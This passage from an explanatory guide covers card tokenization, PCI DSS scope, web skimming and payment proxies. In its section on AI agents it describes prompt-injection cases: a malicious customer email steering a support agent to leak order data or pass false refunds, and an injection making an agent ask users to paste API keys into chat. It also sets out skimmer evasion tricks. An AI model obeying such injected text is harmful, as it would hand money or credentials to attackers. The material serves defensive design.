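NIST rejected another candidate, FF2, before approving any method, because FF2 fell short of the expected 128 bits of security. Hoang and colleagues remarked in 2018 that the attack on FF2 was far less severe than the attacks known by then against FF1 and FF3, the two methods NIST had approved. The first edition of the standard, *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016), approved both for any domain of at least 100 values, and recommended but did not require at least a million.

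After the 2017 attack, NIST temporarily discouraged the use of FF3. In February 2019 it published a draft revision that replaced FF3 with FF3-1 and required a domain of at least 1,000,000 values, which had previously been only a recommendation. Durak and Vaudenay had suggested cutting the tweak from 64 bits to 48, but the designers of FF3 consulted them and settled on 56. After Beyne's attack, a second draft in February 2025 dropped both FF3 and FF3-1, leaving FF1 as the only method. This draft keeps the minimum domain at 1,000,000 values and doesn't change the FF1 calculation, but it forbids floating-point arithmetic, after a rounding bug turned up in a widely used library.

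The revision does not appear to be final. Comments closed on 4 April 2025, and NIST's *Block Cipher Techniques* page still listed it as a draft in March 2026. NIST's *News & Updates* page records no final version between late June and 22 October 2026. The 2016 edition is therefore probably still the official version, and a supplier can truthfully describe FF3 as a method in a current NIST standard, though that should not reassure a merchant much.

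A card token's six middle digits have exactly one million possible values, which just meets the new minimum. If the token must also pass the Luhn check, a designer might encrypt five digits and choose the sixth so that the token passes, but five digits have only 100,000 values, which is below the minimum. Designers usually avoid this problem by encrypting all six digits repeatedly until the result passes, which takes ten attempts on average. If a token keeps an eight-digit prefix and the last four digits, encrypting only the hidden digits can't meet the minimum, because they have just 10,000 combinations. The supplier would have to show fewer real digits or use a vault.

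### What defenders of vaultless tokens reply

Spies, who designed FF1 with Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, answered the early attacks in the same talk. He proposed banning the smallest domains and encrypting other small values twice, which doubles the number of rounds. The difficulty of the 2016 attack rises so steeply with domain size that these measures make it impractical. Bellare and colleagues had themselves written that more rounds would defeat it. Spies also argued that format-preserving encryption lets companies work with protected data without decrypting it, so the real numbers appear in fewer places. A vault offers the same benefit, so his argument supports tokens in general.

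The defence has held up well for FF1. Nobody has published a practical attack on FF1 with a domain of a million or more, and a thief who wanted the PANs would do better to go after the key. The defence has failed for FF3. Spies estimated that the slide from eight rounds to four would still take more than 2^75 operations in practical cases, and that restricting the tweak would fix it. Within a few years, an attack on six-digit values took only 2^30 operations, and Beyne had broken a version with a restricted tweak.

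Ericsson is concerned that NIST now has only one approved method and no fallback, and it has asked for an open call for new designs. FF1 also depends on AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack, found with an AI model, on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the real one. The attack affects no production systems. If a serious flaw in AES emerged, a vault operator could re-encrypt the stored PANs with another cipher and leave every token unchanged. A vaultless supplier would have to compute new tokens for every card, and every merchant would have to replace the old ones in its records.

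## Which systems PCI DSS covers once tokens replace card numbers

A shop that replaces its stored card numbers with tokens usually wants to leave less for a thief to steal and less for an assessor to check. The two often go together, but a shop can achieve either one without the other. The assessor checks what is in scope, meaning the systems, people and processes to which PCI DSS applies. The current standard, the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (version 4.0.1, 2024) from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), has nearly 300 pages of requirements. They range from network controls and logging to physical access and staff policies, so each system that falls out of scope saves a good deal of work.

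### The cardholder data environment

PCI DSS scope centres on the cardholder data environment (CDE), which includes every system, person and process that stores, processes or transmits card data. Card data means the PAN, the name, expiry date and service code that accompany it, and "sensitive authentication data" such as the security code or PIN. The CDE also includes any system with unrestricted connectivity to a system that handles card data, even if it never handles a card number itself.

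Outside the CDE, PCI DSS applies to anything that could affect the security of card data, such as the server that checks administrators' passwords. Intruders often break in through a poorly guarded computer and then move across the network to a more valuable one. On a "flat" network, where every computer can reach every other, everything is in scope, including the label printer in the warehouse. To take a system out of scope, the merchant has to isolate it so well that it couldn't affect the security of card data even if an intruder controlled it.

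Crowe's *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, a guide from an accounting and consulting firm, sorts systems into CDE systems, connected or security-impacting systems, and out-of-scope systems. A connected system has to comply with PCI DSS just as a CDE system does, although the rules on protecting stored PANs have little relevance to a system that stores none.

The name and expiry date count as card data only when they appear with a PAN or inside the CDE. When they are stored with a token in a properly isolated database, PCI DSS treats them as ordinary customer records. The security code counts as card data even without a PAN, so the server in the VGS workshop that received the real security code with an alias would still belong to the CDE.

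### The 2011 conditions

The PCI Security Standards Council's 2011 guidelines start from the position that the whole tokenization system is in scope, along with any system that can exchange a PAN for a token or a token for a PAN. A system that holds only tokens may fall out of scope if it meets several conditions:

- Nobody can feasibly work out a PAN from the tokens, even with some known pairs of tokens and PANs.
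- An intruder who takes over the system still can't retrieve a PAN.
- The system is isolated from every person and program that can detokenize its tokens, and from the vault and its keys.
- It has no connection to the tokenization system or the CDE, and holds no credentials for any part of the CDE.
- It receives no card data by any other route.
- If it used to hold PANs, somebody has checked that no trace of them remains.

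Only the first condition concerns the token itself. Most merchants would have trouble with the others, which concern the system around it. The guidelines put a merchant's environment in scope if the merchant can retrieve PANs, so it makes no difference whether it has ever done so. Even a perfectly random token does little to reduce scope on a server that also holds a password for the vault.

The last two conditions are easy to overlook. A shop that converts its order database to tokens may still have PANs in last year's backups. Customers also send unsolicited card numbers in emails and chat messages. Under version 4.0.1, the merchant can either bring that channel into the CDE and secure it, or securely delete the data and take steps to stop more from arriving the same way.

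### Eight systems of a web shop

Suppose the shoe shop runs eight systems on one network. Customers type their card numbers into the shop's own checkout page, and the order database stores them. The shop then signs up with a tokenization supplier, which runs the vault. The payment server sends each new PAN to the supplier and receives a token, and the shop deletes its old PANs, including those in the backups.

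The shop also divides its network. The checkout server, payment server, login server and refund tool stay on one side, and the other four systems move to the other, with no link between the two sides. Each day, those other four collect a file of orders and tokens from the supplier's reporting service, which can't reach the vault.

| System | Before | After | Reason for the later class |
|---|---|---|---|
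| Checkout server | CDE | CDE | Customers still type PANs into it |
| Payment server | CDE | CDE | Exchanges PANs for tokens |
| Login server | Security-impacting | Security-impacting | Controls who can log in to the checkout server |
| Refund tool | CDE | Connected | Sends tokens to the payment server but can't see PANs |
| Order database | CDE | Out | Holds only tokens |
| Sales analysis database | CDE | Out | Links purchases by token |
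| Customer support tool | CDE | Out | Shows the last four digits, which the token keeps |
| Warehouse system | Connected | Out | No longer shares a network with PANs |

All eight systems were in scope before tokenization, and four remain in scope afterwards. The checkout server is hard to remove from scope because no token exists until the customer has typed the card number. A merchant can reduce its scope further by having the supplier provide the payment form, which also changes the self-assessment questionnaire it fills in.

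The daily file is less direct than having the payment server write each token straight into the order database, but it avoids connecting that database to the CDE. Connected systems stay in scope under the 2011 guidelines, and version 4.0.1 also requires merchants to include them when they confirm their scope each year. Many shops would probably accept a few more systems in scope to get their orders at once.

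Thieves would still find much less to steal from those shops. If the shop had bought the tokens but left all eight systems on one flat network, every system would remain in scope, and the assessor would have nearly as much to check as before. But a thief who copied the order database would get tokens instead of years of card numbers. If the thief then reached the checkout server, they could collect only the cards that customers used during the intrusion.

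### The "reveal card" button

Suppose a customer disputes a payment and the bank asks for the full card number. To save time, a developer adds a "reveal card" button to the customer support tool. When an employee presses it, the tool sends the supplier the token and a credential that proves the request comes from the shop, then displays the PAN.

A button now lets the support tool exchange a token for a PAN, which puts the tool in scope under the 2011 guidelines. Under version 4.0.1, the tool belongs to the CDE because it processes and transmits PANs. The computers on which employees read the PANs also belong to the CDE. The order database, the sales analysis database and the warehouse system share a network with the support tool. Unless the shop isolates the tool from them, they come back into scope too, and the shop loses the whole reduction.

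Telling employees to press the button only in disputes, or hiding it from the screen, would not change the result, because the credential would still be on the server, where an intruder could use it without the button. If the order database held a million tokens, the intruder could request a million PANs, subject to whatever limits the supplier places on detokenization. Adding the button therefore removes much of the protection against theft as well as the saving on the audit.

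The shop could avoid this by having one employee look up disputed cards on an isolated computer, or by letting the supplier deal with the bank. Support staff can usually manage with the last four digits, as Braintree's customer did.

### Tokens that can start a payment

A thief who can pay with a token may not need the PAN, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. The PCI Security Standards Council calls a token that can itself start a payment a high-value token, and warns that it may be as valuable to an attacker as the card number it replaced. Such a token might be in scope even if nobody can turn it back into a PAN. In its guidelines, the Council calls for extra controls to detect and prevent fraud, and refers merchants to their acquirer or the card brands for the exact requirements.

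It isn't obvious which tokens belong in this category, but tokens like Braintree's, which merchants use to charge stored cards, come close. Suppose a shoe shop's server needs only a token and the shop's API key to charge a returning customer. A thief who copies only the tokens can't use them at another shop, or at this one without the key. But a thief who takes over the server that holds both can use any of the tokens to buy shoes on a customer's card.

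Lane (2011) made the same point about refunds in *Tokenization Guidance*. A hacker who can use a token to force a repayment can make money without breaking into the vault. The refund tool in the worked example is therefore more dangerous than its class suggests. It can't reveal a PAN, but an intruder might use it to pay out the shop's money.

High-value tokens are the clearest case in which a merchant could reduce what it has to audit without much reducing what a thief could steal. The conditions for taking a system out of scope are almost entirely about recovering the PAN. A merchant could meet them all, persuade an assessor that its order database is out of scope, and still store tokens there that a thief with the right key could spend. A cautious merchant would check whether each system can move money as well as whether it can obtain a PAN.

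### Did the guidelines settle anything?

When the Council launched its tokenization guidance, it said in a statement carried by CStore Decisions, a trade magazine for convenience stores, that the guidance would show how tokenization could help merchants reduce the scope of an assessment. Two months later, Lane, an analyst at the research firm Securosis, criticized the chapter on scope for offering "considerations" but no definite standard. Merchants had to evaluate every token and every system to find out whether PCI DSS applied, so Lane doubted that they would save anything on the audit. The guidance had no test procedures and no questionnaire for smaller merchants. Lane also thought that assessors would keep everything in scope, because they would be blamed first if an excluded system led to a breach.

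Lane proposed a shorter rule, under which a system is outside the scope of PCI DSS if it has replaced all its card numbers with random tokens and has no way to retrieve card data.

The complaint about evaluation seems overstated, since confirming once a year that the warehouse system is isolated takes far less work than applying the full standard to it. Lane's rule is also too lenient if it ignores the network, because an intruder could use a token-only database next to the payment server as a way in. But the criticism of the incentives was fair. The guidelines used hedged phrases such as "possibly out of scope" and left the decision to people who had little to gain from ruling a system out of scope.

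PCI SSC's *The AI Exchange* page shows that the Council was still issuing guidance on version 4.0.1 in July 2026. That version answers part of the objection by giving merchants a general test of whether an intruder who controlled the system could affect the security of card data. According to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*, the test previously covered any effect on the security of the CDE. The change should favour token-only systems, because the merchant can concentrate on whether there is any path from the system to a PAN.

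However, the standard's chapter on scope doesn't mention tokens, and it states that supplements such as the 2011 guidelines do not "supersede, replace, or extend" PCI DSS. The 2011 conditions are therefore good evidence of what the Council thinks, but an assessor has to use the standard's general rules to decide which systems are in scope.

It is still unclear whether vaultless tokens are in scope. Lane wanted the Council to declare that an encrypted card number is not a token and stays in scope. The Council did not go that far in its 2011 guidelines, but it described a token made by reversible encryption as an encrypted PAN and promised further study. Under version 4.0.1, encryption alone is generally not enough to take card data out of scope, and encrypted data stays in scope wherever its holder can also get the key. A service provider that stores data encrypted by its customers, and has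 no access to the key, may be able to exclude that data. A merchant whose supplier computes the tokens and keeps the key is in much the same position, but the exemption is for service providers. Such a merchant would do well to get its acquirer's view in writing before treating the tokens as out of scope.

Acquirers and card brands decide how merchants must demonstrate compliance. According to *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331* (2026), by the security vendor Reflectiz, the Council revised that FAQ on 4 August 2026. Previously, merchants undergoing a full assessment could agree with their assessor to rule out certain requirements using the criteria for a self-assessment questionnaire. They now have to consult their acquirers and card brands first.

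Lane's complaint about liability has led to the least change. The 2011 guidelines gave merchants ultimate responsibility for a tokenization system, although few merchants can judge whether a supplier has built one properly. Under version 4.0.1, merchants are still responsible for card data they hand to a supplier. They must check the supplier's compliance status at least once a year, and using a compliant supplier doesn't make them compliant. The supplier's vault may also hold PANs from thousands of other shops, and somebody still has to guard and audit those numbers after tokenization removes them from the shops.

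### An AI agent that works with card data

In September 2025, PCI SSC published a list of principles for AI systems in payments. Most are recommendations. The only one worded as a "must" is that an AI system has to meet whatever PCI requirements apply to it, even if its workings are hard to understand. The scope test for the support tool therefore applies to an agent too, and an attacker could plausibly take control of the agent through prompt injection.

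Suppose the shoe shop hands customer support to an AI agent, which reads customers' emails and looks up their orders. If the agent can reach only the order database, it sees tokens and the last four digits of each card. An attacker who sends it a malicious email might learn what other customers bought, but could not get a PAN from the database. The agent could stay out of scope on the same terms as the old support tool. However, some customers will put their card numbers in their emails, so the shop needs to remove the numbers before the agent reads them.

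If the shop lets the agent issue refunds through the refund tool, the agent becomes a connected system and is in scope. It still has no PANs to reveal, but it can now send money to the wrong person, which tokens don't prevent.

With access to the "reveal card" function, the agent belongs to the CDE, and it brings more into scope than the old support tool did. The PAN enters the context window, so any outside company that runs the model also receives it. The compliance guide from jPOS, a payment software project, treats agents as a new category of privileged system and discusses classifying model providers as third-party service providers. PCI SSC recommends logging an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible so that people can trace what it did, but if the prompts contain PANs, the log becomes another store of card numbers to protect.

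In its principles, the Council advises against trusting an AI system with "high-impact secrets" or unprotected sensitive data, such as cryptographic keys, unsecured card data, and API access tokens and user credentials that are not specific to that AI. The shop's general credential for the vault is such a secret. The agent may have its own credentials if they are limited to its task and the shop can easily revoke them. The Council also suggests binding them to the agent where possible, so that a thief can't use them from elsewhere. PCI DSS exists to protect card data, so its reasoning about scope may not carry over to API keys in general.

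The Council also recommends treating the agent as a potential "malicious insider" when the shop analyses threats or rehearses its response to an attack. An insider doesn't have to break in, so the shop has to ask what the agent could do with its existing access if it turned against the shop. An instruction such as "never reveal a card number" therefore does very little to take the agent out of scope. The instruction might work on most days, but the agent can still retrieve the PAN, just as the support tool could when the developer hid the button.

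For agents that need to make payments, the principles suggest payment tokens or single-use PANs, which can limit both PCI DSS scope and the damage if something goes wrong. An agent that only needs to recognize a card can use a shortened PAN. Limits on total spending, on the merchant or on how long the number works can reduce the risk further, but the Council notes that these are beyond the scope of PCI requirements. A £60 limit on a shopping agent's card number would therefore restrict how much a thief could spend, but it would not shorten the audit.

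The Council added more detailed guidance in October 2026. The guidance is not mandatory, and the standard takes precedence over it (IT Business Net, *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments*, 2026). *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends explicit human approval for any agent action that involves unencrypted card data. The guidance also recommends enforcing access limits through independent controls, such as network isolation, which fits the view that instructions to the model are not enough.

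The guidance also advises against combining sensitive data, a way to communicate with the outside world and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. The shoe shop's agent would have all three if it read customers' emails, replied to them and could reveal card numbers. The shop could instead use one agent to read and answer emails, and another to handle refunds without seeing the emails. An attacker who deceived the email agent could still make it pass on a false refund request, so the refund agent or a person would need to check the request against the original order.

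## Hosted payment fields and theft at the point of entry

The shoe shop's checkout server stayed in scope because customers typed their card numbers into the shop's own page, before any token existed. A shop can avoid receiving card numbers by using hosted fields, which are input boxes that its payment processor supplies. Because hosted fields keep card numbers off the shop's server, thieves now attack the page around them.

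### How a hosted field works

Hosted fields rely on the iframe, a window in one web page that displays another. In the £60 shoe sale, they would work like this:

1. The customer opens the shop's checkout page. Code in the page tells the browser to open an iframe at the processor's web address.
2. The processor's server sends the card fields directly to the browser, in fonts and colours that match the shop's.
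3. The customer types the PAN, expiry date and security code into the iframe, which sends them to the processor.
4. The processor stores the PAN, creates a token and returns it to the iframe, which passes it to the shop's page.
5. The page sends the token to the shop's server, which asks the processor to charge £60 to it.

Both pages are open in the same browser, but the browser's same-origin rule stops the shop's page from reading the card number out of the iframe. A page's origin is essentially the web address of the site that served it, and a script in a page from one origin can't read the contents of a page from another.

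A script takes the origin of the page it runs in, whichever server it came from. If the shoe shop adds a visitor counter from another company, the counter can read everything on the shop's page, including the customer's name and address, but not the card fields, because they belong to the processor's page.

```
Shop's page (shoeshop.example)
   name, address, order button      <- scripts on the page can read these

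   +-- iframe (processor.example) --+
   |   card number, expiry, code    |  <- scripts on the page can't
   +--------------------------------+
```

### Redirects and forms the merchant serves

A shop can instead redirect the customer to a page on the processor's site, or serve the card form itself. If it serves the form, it can collect the PAN on its own server or have the browser post it directly to the processor. The method affects which self-assessment questionnaire the merchant may fill in. Questionnaire A, which is far shorter than a full assessment, is for online merchants that outsource all their card handling. According to *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing*, a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a merchant whose website delivers any part of the payment form can't use questionnaire A but may qualify for the longer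 questionnaire A-EP.

| Arrangement | Who serves the card fields | Where the PAN goes | Can scripts on the shop's page read the fields? | Likely questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's form, sent to the shop | Shop | Shop, then processor | Yes | D, the fullest |
| Shop's form, sent directly | Shop | Processor | Yes | A-EP |
| Hosted fields | Processor | Processor | No | A |
| Full redirect | Processor | Processor | No | A |

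Like hosted fields, the directly posted form keeps the PAN off the shop's server. But any script on the page can copy the number as the customer types it into the form, so keeping card numbers off the server is not enough to protect them.

A full redirect separates the two sites more cleanly than an iframe does, because the shop's page is gone by the time the card fields appear. Many shops still prefer hosted fields, which let the customer pay without appearing to leave the shop.

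### How thieves get around the iframe

The same-origin rule protects whatever the customer types into the real iframe, but it can't guarantee that the customer is typing into the real one. *Fake Payment Fields* (2026), published by Report URI, a company that sells website monitoring, explains that a script in the shop's page can remove the iframe, hide it, shrink it to nothing or draw other fields beside it, all without reading anything inside it. The customer sees a familiar form on the genuine website, with the correct address and padlock, and types the card number into the thief's fields.

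Security researchers call this kind of theft web skimming, or Magecart, after a group of gangs that attacked shops running Magento software. PCI SSC's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In silent skimming, a script copies the details in the background while the sale goes through normally. In double-entry skimming, the customer fills in a false form, sees an error, then retypes everything in the real one. Double entry is easier to notice, but it suits attacks on hosted fields because the customer still has to complete the real form before the shop can be paid.

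The thief first has to get a script onto the page, and can do this by breaking into the shop's server or by going through a supplier whose scripts the shop already loads. Helme (2026) reports in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* that on 16 November 2026, visitors to the websites of 178 organisations, including IKEA and HSBC, received malicious code through a single supplier of website-testing software. A card thief could also use this route.

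Thieves can also add scripts to a shop's website by getting into its tag manager account. Marketing staff use tag managers to add scripts without asking a programmer. In a campaign that Report URI tracked, the attackers used Google Tag Manager to replace Stripe's hosted fields with a copy. A list of approved script sources would not have stopped them, because the shop had already approved Google Tag Manager.

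### Two skimming cases

Researchers at Jscrambler, which sells protection against malicious scripts, found 49 shops infected in one campaign against hosted fields. *Stripe API Skimming Campaign* (Fortuna, Alves and Marrucho, 2025) traces the campaign back to at least 20 August 2024. Most of the shops used WooCommerce, a shop system for WordPress websites. The attackers probably got in through flaws or faulty settings in such software. They planted a small script that looked like Google Analytics. That script fetched a second, which fetched the skimmer.

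The skimmer hid Stripe's iframe and the "Place Order" button and put fakes in their place. When the customer entered a card, the skimmer used an outdated Stripe interface to check whether the card was valid, and sent only valid details to the attackers. This helped it avoid detection, since security researchers often test checkouts with invalid numbers. It then displayed an error and asked the customer to reload the page. It left a marker in the browser so that it wouldn't run again, and the customer could then pay through the real form.

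The shop would therefore have received a genuine token for a genuine order, with nothing in its payment records to suggest a theft. Fortuna and colleagues emphasized that they had found no flaw in Stripe's systems, and the attack didn't require one. The researchers considered their count of 49 an underestimate. They contacted the infected shops, but only 15 had removed the scripts or were otherwise free of the active threat when the results were reported.

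The other case involved a much larger business, one of the world's ten largest supermarket chains, with about €100 billion in annual revenue. Sansec's *Digital skimmer hits global supermarket chain* (2026) describes a skimmer on an online store belonging to the chain. Sansec, which sells malware scanners for online shops, detected it on 16 February 2026. The skimmer collected customers' card details through a fake form in the store's checkout, then sent the customers to the real payment form, where they had to enter the details again. CyberInsider identifies PayPlug as the provider of the real form.

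Sansec tried six times to warn the chain, through its contact address, its published security address and a message to its head of security. It got no reply, and the skimmer was still running four days later. Sansec didn't estimate how many cards the thieves took.

A full redirect offers little protection against such an attack, because the customer fills in the false form before leaving the shop's site. Redirects prevent scripts on the shop's page from accessing the real form, but the supermarket's customers had already entered their details in the false one.

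Shop staff may never see the false form either. The supermarket skimmer looked for signs that the visitor was a store administrator and stopped if it found any. The security company Silent Push found the same trick in a separate campaign that had run since at least January 2022. That skimmer deleted itself from the page if it detected the toolbar that WordPress shows to logged-in staff. An owner who tests the checkout while logged in could therefore miss the skimmer.

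### How many shops are infected

Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*, which has the broadest recent count, found more than 10,500 skimmer infections active at some point in 2025, more than 7,300 of them new. The company estimates that they exposed at least 23.4 million transactions, based on the length of the infections and the shops' visitor numbers, but a map caption in the same report gives 16 million. The infection count is probably more reliable.

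Researchers have reported several large campaigns since then. Helme (2026), in *HexMage, Ten Weeks Later*, counted 533 shops infected on 12 November 2026 with a skimmer that shows a fake card form with Stripe's card icons. The operator had been setting up infrastructure since March. Another security company had named 26 infected shops in an earlier report, and 25 of them appeared to have removed the skimmer by November.

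Antipov (2026), in *Массовая эксплуатация 0day Magento и Adobe Commerce*, relays an even larger figure from a Cybernews investigation, which found at least 3,834 compromised websites, mostly shops. The figure came from the attacker's own server, which the attacker had left open. The attacks began around 4 September 2026, three days before Adobe released a fix for the flaw in its shop software. The shops had processed at least two million orders since the start of the year, but the investigators couldn't tell how many cards the attacker had stolen.

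These totals may overlap, and most come from companies that sell protection. They also don't show how many of the shops used hosted fields. But they leave little doubt that skimming remained common after hosted fields became widespread.

The September attacker also stole the shops' private keys for payment services such as Braintree. According to Antipov, a thief might use such keys to make fraudulent charges or refunds. Any high-value tokens on a shop's server would be exposed too. Hosted fields keep the PAN off that server, but whoever controls the server can still choose which form the customer sees.

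### The rules on payment page scripts

PCI SSC added two requirements on scripts to PCI DSS in 2022 and gave merchants until 31 March 2025 to comply. One of these, Requirement 6.4.3, is meant to keep malicious scripts off payment pages. The merchant needs a way to confirm that each script running on the page is authorized and a way to check that it has not been tampered with. The merchant also has to keep an inventory with a written reason for each script, which a small shop could do in a spreadsheet.

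Requirement 11.6.1 is meant to catch whatever gets through. The merchant must have a system that checks the page's scripts and the security settings sent with the page, as the customer's browser receives them, and alerts staff to unauthorized changes. The system must check at least once a week unless the merchant's risk analysis justifies a different interval.

Both requirements also apply to scripts on a merchant's page that contains a processor's iframe. The merchant is responsible for the scripts outside the iframe, and the processor for those inside it.

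An inventory of individual scripts could expose a malicious tag that came through an approved tag manager. In *SuperPixel*, Helme (2026) reports finding a skimmer on more than 100 shops. The attackers had added about a megabyte of malware to script files that the shops already hosted, so no unfamiliar script or supplier appeared on the page. The integrity check would have revealed the change by comparing the files with the originals.

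Weekly checks are less reassuring, because the supermarket skimmer could have collected cards for four days and disappeared between two of them. PCI SSC recommends more frequent monitoring where feasible. A scanner may also receive a clean page. *953 Online Stores Infected in Long-Lasting Malware Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a campaign infected 953 stores from July 2025 and that the planted code sometimes did nothing, to avoid detection.

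### Questionnaire A and FAQ 1588

On 30 January 2025, two months before the deadline, PCI SSC removed both requirements from questionnaire A, along with the related requirement for a risk analysis. In their place, it added a condition that a merchant using the questionnaire must confirm that its site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect its e-commerce systems.

Merchants were unsure what this meant. SecurityMetrics' *Further Clarification on SAQ A Updates* lists some of their questions, such as whether "site" now meant the entire website and how a merchant could vouch for fields that the processor supplied. PCI SSC responded on 28 February with FAQ 1588, *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria*. Under the FAQ, a merchant with an embedded payment form can either protect its page with techniques such as those in 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 or get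 confirmation from its processor that the form, if installed as instructed, includes techniques that protect the page from script attacks.

The condition does not apply to merchants that redirect customers to the processor's site. PCI SSC's March 2025 guidance is less clear about these merchants. Its chapter on scope exempts redirecting pages from requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1, but its table of responsibilities lists the merchant as responsible for any scripts on those pages.

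#### The case for the change

In *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, Malone (2025) explained for the Council that the change followed feedback that the requirements were complex to implement. Merchants that use questionnaire A don't store, process or transmit card data electronically, and many are small. The Council wanted to balance security against what it could reasonably ask of them. Malone added that the requirements remain in PCI DSS itself.

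Involving processors makes practical sense. The owner of a small shoe shop probably can't judge whether a megabyte of script is safe, and an inventory compiled by someone who doesn't understand the scripts would be of little use. A processor has specialists, and can build the same defence into the payment forms of thousands of shops. Report URI suggests checking that the real iframe is present and has the expected size after the page loads, and a processor could supply this check with its form.

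#### The case against it

John Elliott, who works with Jscrambler, made the main objections in *FAQ 1588 Just Landed*. Jscrambler sells tools for meeting the two requirements, so it had a commercial interest in keeping those requirements in force. Elliott complained about the late timing and loose wording, and doubted that processors would be willing to give the confirmations. It was also unclear whether the protective techniques worked or who had tested them. Elliott noted that Jscrambler's researchers had seen many viable attacks on processors' iframes from the surrounding page.

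The processor is poorly placed to make such a promise. It controls its own iframe, but a thief can build a false form entirely from code in the shop's page. Any check the processor adds to that page runs alongside the malicious script, which may be able to disable it. Confirming that the form "includes techniques" against attacks is also much weaker than confirming that the attacks will fail.

Removing the requirements from questionnaire A also left a gap in protection against malicious scripts, which are probably the main remaining threat to customers' cards when a merchant uses hosted fields. Such a merchant has few other card numbers for an attacker to steal. The exemption for redirects seems hardest to justify, because the supermarket's skimmer stole card details before customers reached the real payment form.

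Recorded Future found no apparent fall in the impact of skimming after the requirements took effect, and concluded that compliance rules alone are probably not enough. Questionnaire A had already excused many shops, and others may have ignored the rules, so the requirements may still work where merchants follow them. The finding suggests that the threat was serious enough to justify asking something of small merchants. A better compromise would have been to keep a simple duty to remove unnecessary scripts from the checkout page, and leave the technical monitoring to the processor or another specialist.

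### Keys pasted into a chat

The shoe shop can have a perfect vault and random tokens, but a thief's script can still steal its customers' card numbers before they are tokenized. Merchants therefore have to protect the point of entry separately, even if they never store card numbers.

Credentials given to AI agents can also be exposed at the point of entry. A user who wants an agent to manage an online service may paste an API key into the chat. The key is then in the context window, and the company that runs the model has received it. The chat history may keep another copy. If the user later stores the key in a credential proxy and gives the agent a placeholder, those earlier copies remain.

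The equivalent of a hosted field is a form outside the chat that sends the key directly to the credential proxy and gives the agent only a placeholder. Fly.io used this idea in its own application with SSOkenizer, which receives OAuth credentials before the application can read them.

A separate form would not prevent the equivalent of double-entry skimming. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent report that the connection had failed and ask the user to paste the key into the chat. The user would have no more reason for suspicion than a shopper who sees a card form reload. If developers never ask for keys in the chat, such a request would look more suspicious. They can also scan messages for strings that look like keys and block any message that contains one before it reaches the model.

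If a key is exposed anyway, the user can usually revoke it and create another within minutes, without waiting for a new card in the post. But the user first has to realize that the key was exposed, and may not if the request for it in the chat was convincing.

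## Outbound proxies that swap aliases for card numbers

With hosted fields and a vault, the shoe shop can charge returning customers without ever holding a card number, as long as it stays with the processor that issued its tokens. Other companies can't use those tokens. If the shop wants a second processor, perhaps because the first charges too much for foreign cards, it has to send that processor the PAN. PayPal's *Forward API*, which describes a Braintree service, gives the example of card-linked offers, which reward customers for paying with a particular card and typically require the merchant to send the full number to an issuer or card network. A travel site might likewise have to pass a customer's card number to an insurer.

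An outbound proxy lets the shop send a PAN to the second processor without handling the PAN itself. The shop writes the request that the processor expects, with an alias in place of the PAN, and sends it through the proxy. The proxy replaces the alias with the PAN and forwards the request. If the shop instead got the PAN from its vault and sent it directly, its server would become part of the cardholder data environment.

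### A payment through VGS

VGS can place a proxy on each side of the merchant's server. VGS uses "redact" for replacing a real value with an alias, and "reveal" for the reverse. The merchant sets the rules for each direction in a route.

An inbound route handles requests to the merchant. VGS's *Inbound Routes* explains that the checkout page sends the customer's details to a VGS address instead of the merchant's own. VGS replaces the card number and security code with aliases before the request reaches the merchant, as in the earlier workshop example.

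An outbound route handles requests from the merchant to other companies. Another page of the workshop, VGS's *Outbound Routes*, sets one up for the processor Checkout.com:

1. The trainee enters `https://api.sandbox.checkout.com`, Checkout.com's test address, as the destination.
2. A filter limits the route's work to requests for the path `/tokens` that contain JSON, a common format for structured data.
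3. The filter tells VGS to reveal the field `$.number`, which means the field called "number" at the top level of the message.
4. A second filter does the same for `$.cvc`, the security code.

Here is the shop's request before and after the swap, in simplified form:

```
POST https://api.sandbox.checkout.com/tokens

The shop sends
   number:  4111118052331111
   expiry:  03 / 30
   cvc:     tok_sandbox_bt1okrcfHzkEkcErBaet2m

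Checkout.com receives
   number:  4111111111111111
   expiry:  03 / 30
   cvc:     737
```

VGS keeps card security codes for an hour by default. If the customer comes back after that, the shop has to ask for the code again or do without it.

The shop's software still addresses its request to Checkout.com, but a network setting routes it through VGS. An ordinary proxy can't read an encrypted request, so the shop installs a certificate that lets VGS decrypt the request, make the swap and encrypt it again for Checkout.com. The shop proves its identity to VGS with a username and password. One sample Go program on VGS's *Outbound Routes* documentation page turns off the certificate check. A developer who copied it into a live system could send the password to an impostor.

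Routes can also change replies. VGS's *Card Issuing* describes a company that offers its customers a new payment card. One outbound route reveals the applicant's social security number to a credit bureau. Another redacts the new card number in the issuing platform's reply before the reply reaches the company's server. When the customer wants to see the card, an inbound route reveals the number on its way to the customer's browser.

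VGS's *Proxy Usage* warns against revealing values in requests from the proxy to the merchant's own server, because this would send the card number to the system the merchant wanted to protect.

### A payment through Basis Theory

Basis Theory, another vault company, lets the merchant put the instructions in the request itself. The merchant sends the request to Basis Theory's address and names the real destination in a header, a line of information that comes before the body. In the body, an expression in double braces marks each value to insert.

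Basis Theory's *Detokenization* shows a request to Spreedly, a payments company. Shortened to two fields, it looks like this:

```
BT-PROXY-URL: https://core.spreedly.com/v1/payment_methods.json

The merchant sends
   "number":     "{{ token: 815029c2-29ec-4fc2-8cd4-99feb3ee582c
                     | json: '$.data.number' }}"
   "full_name":  "John Doe"

Spreedly receives
   "number":     "4242424242424242"
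   "full_name":  "John Doe"
```

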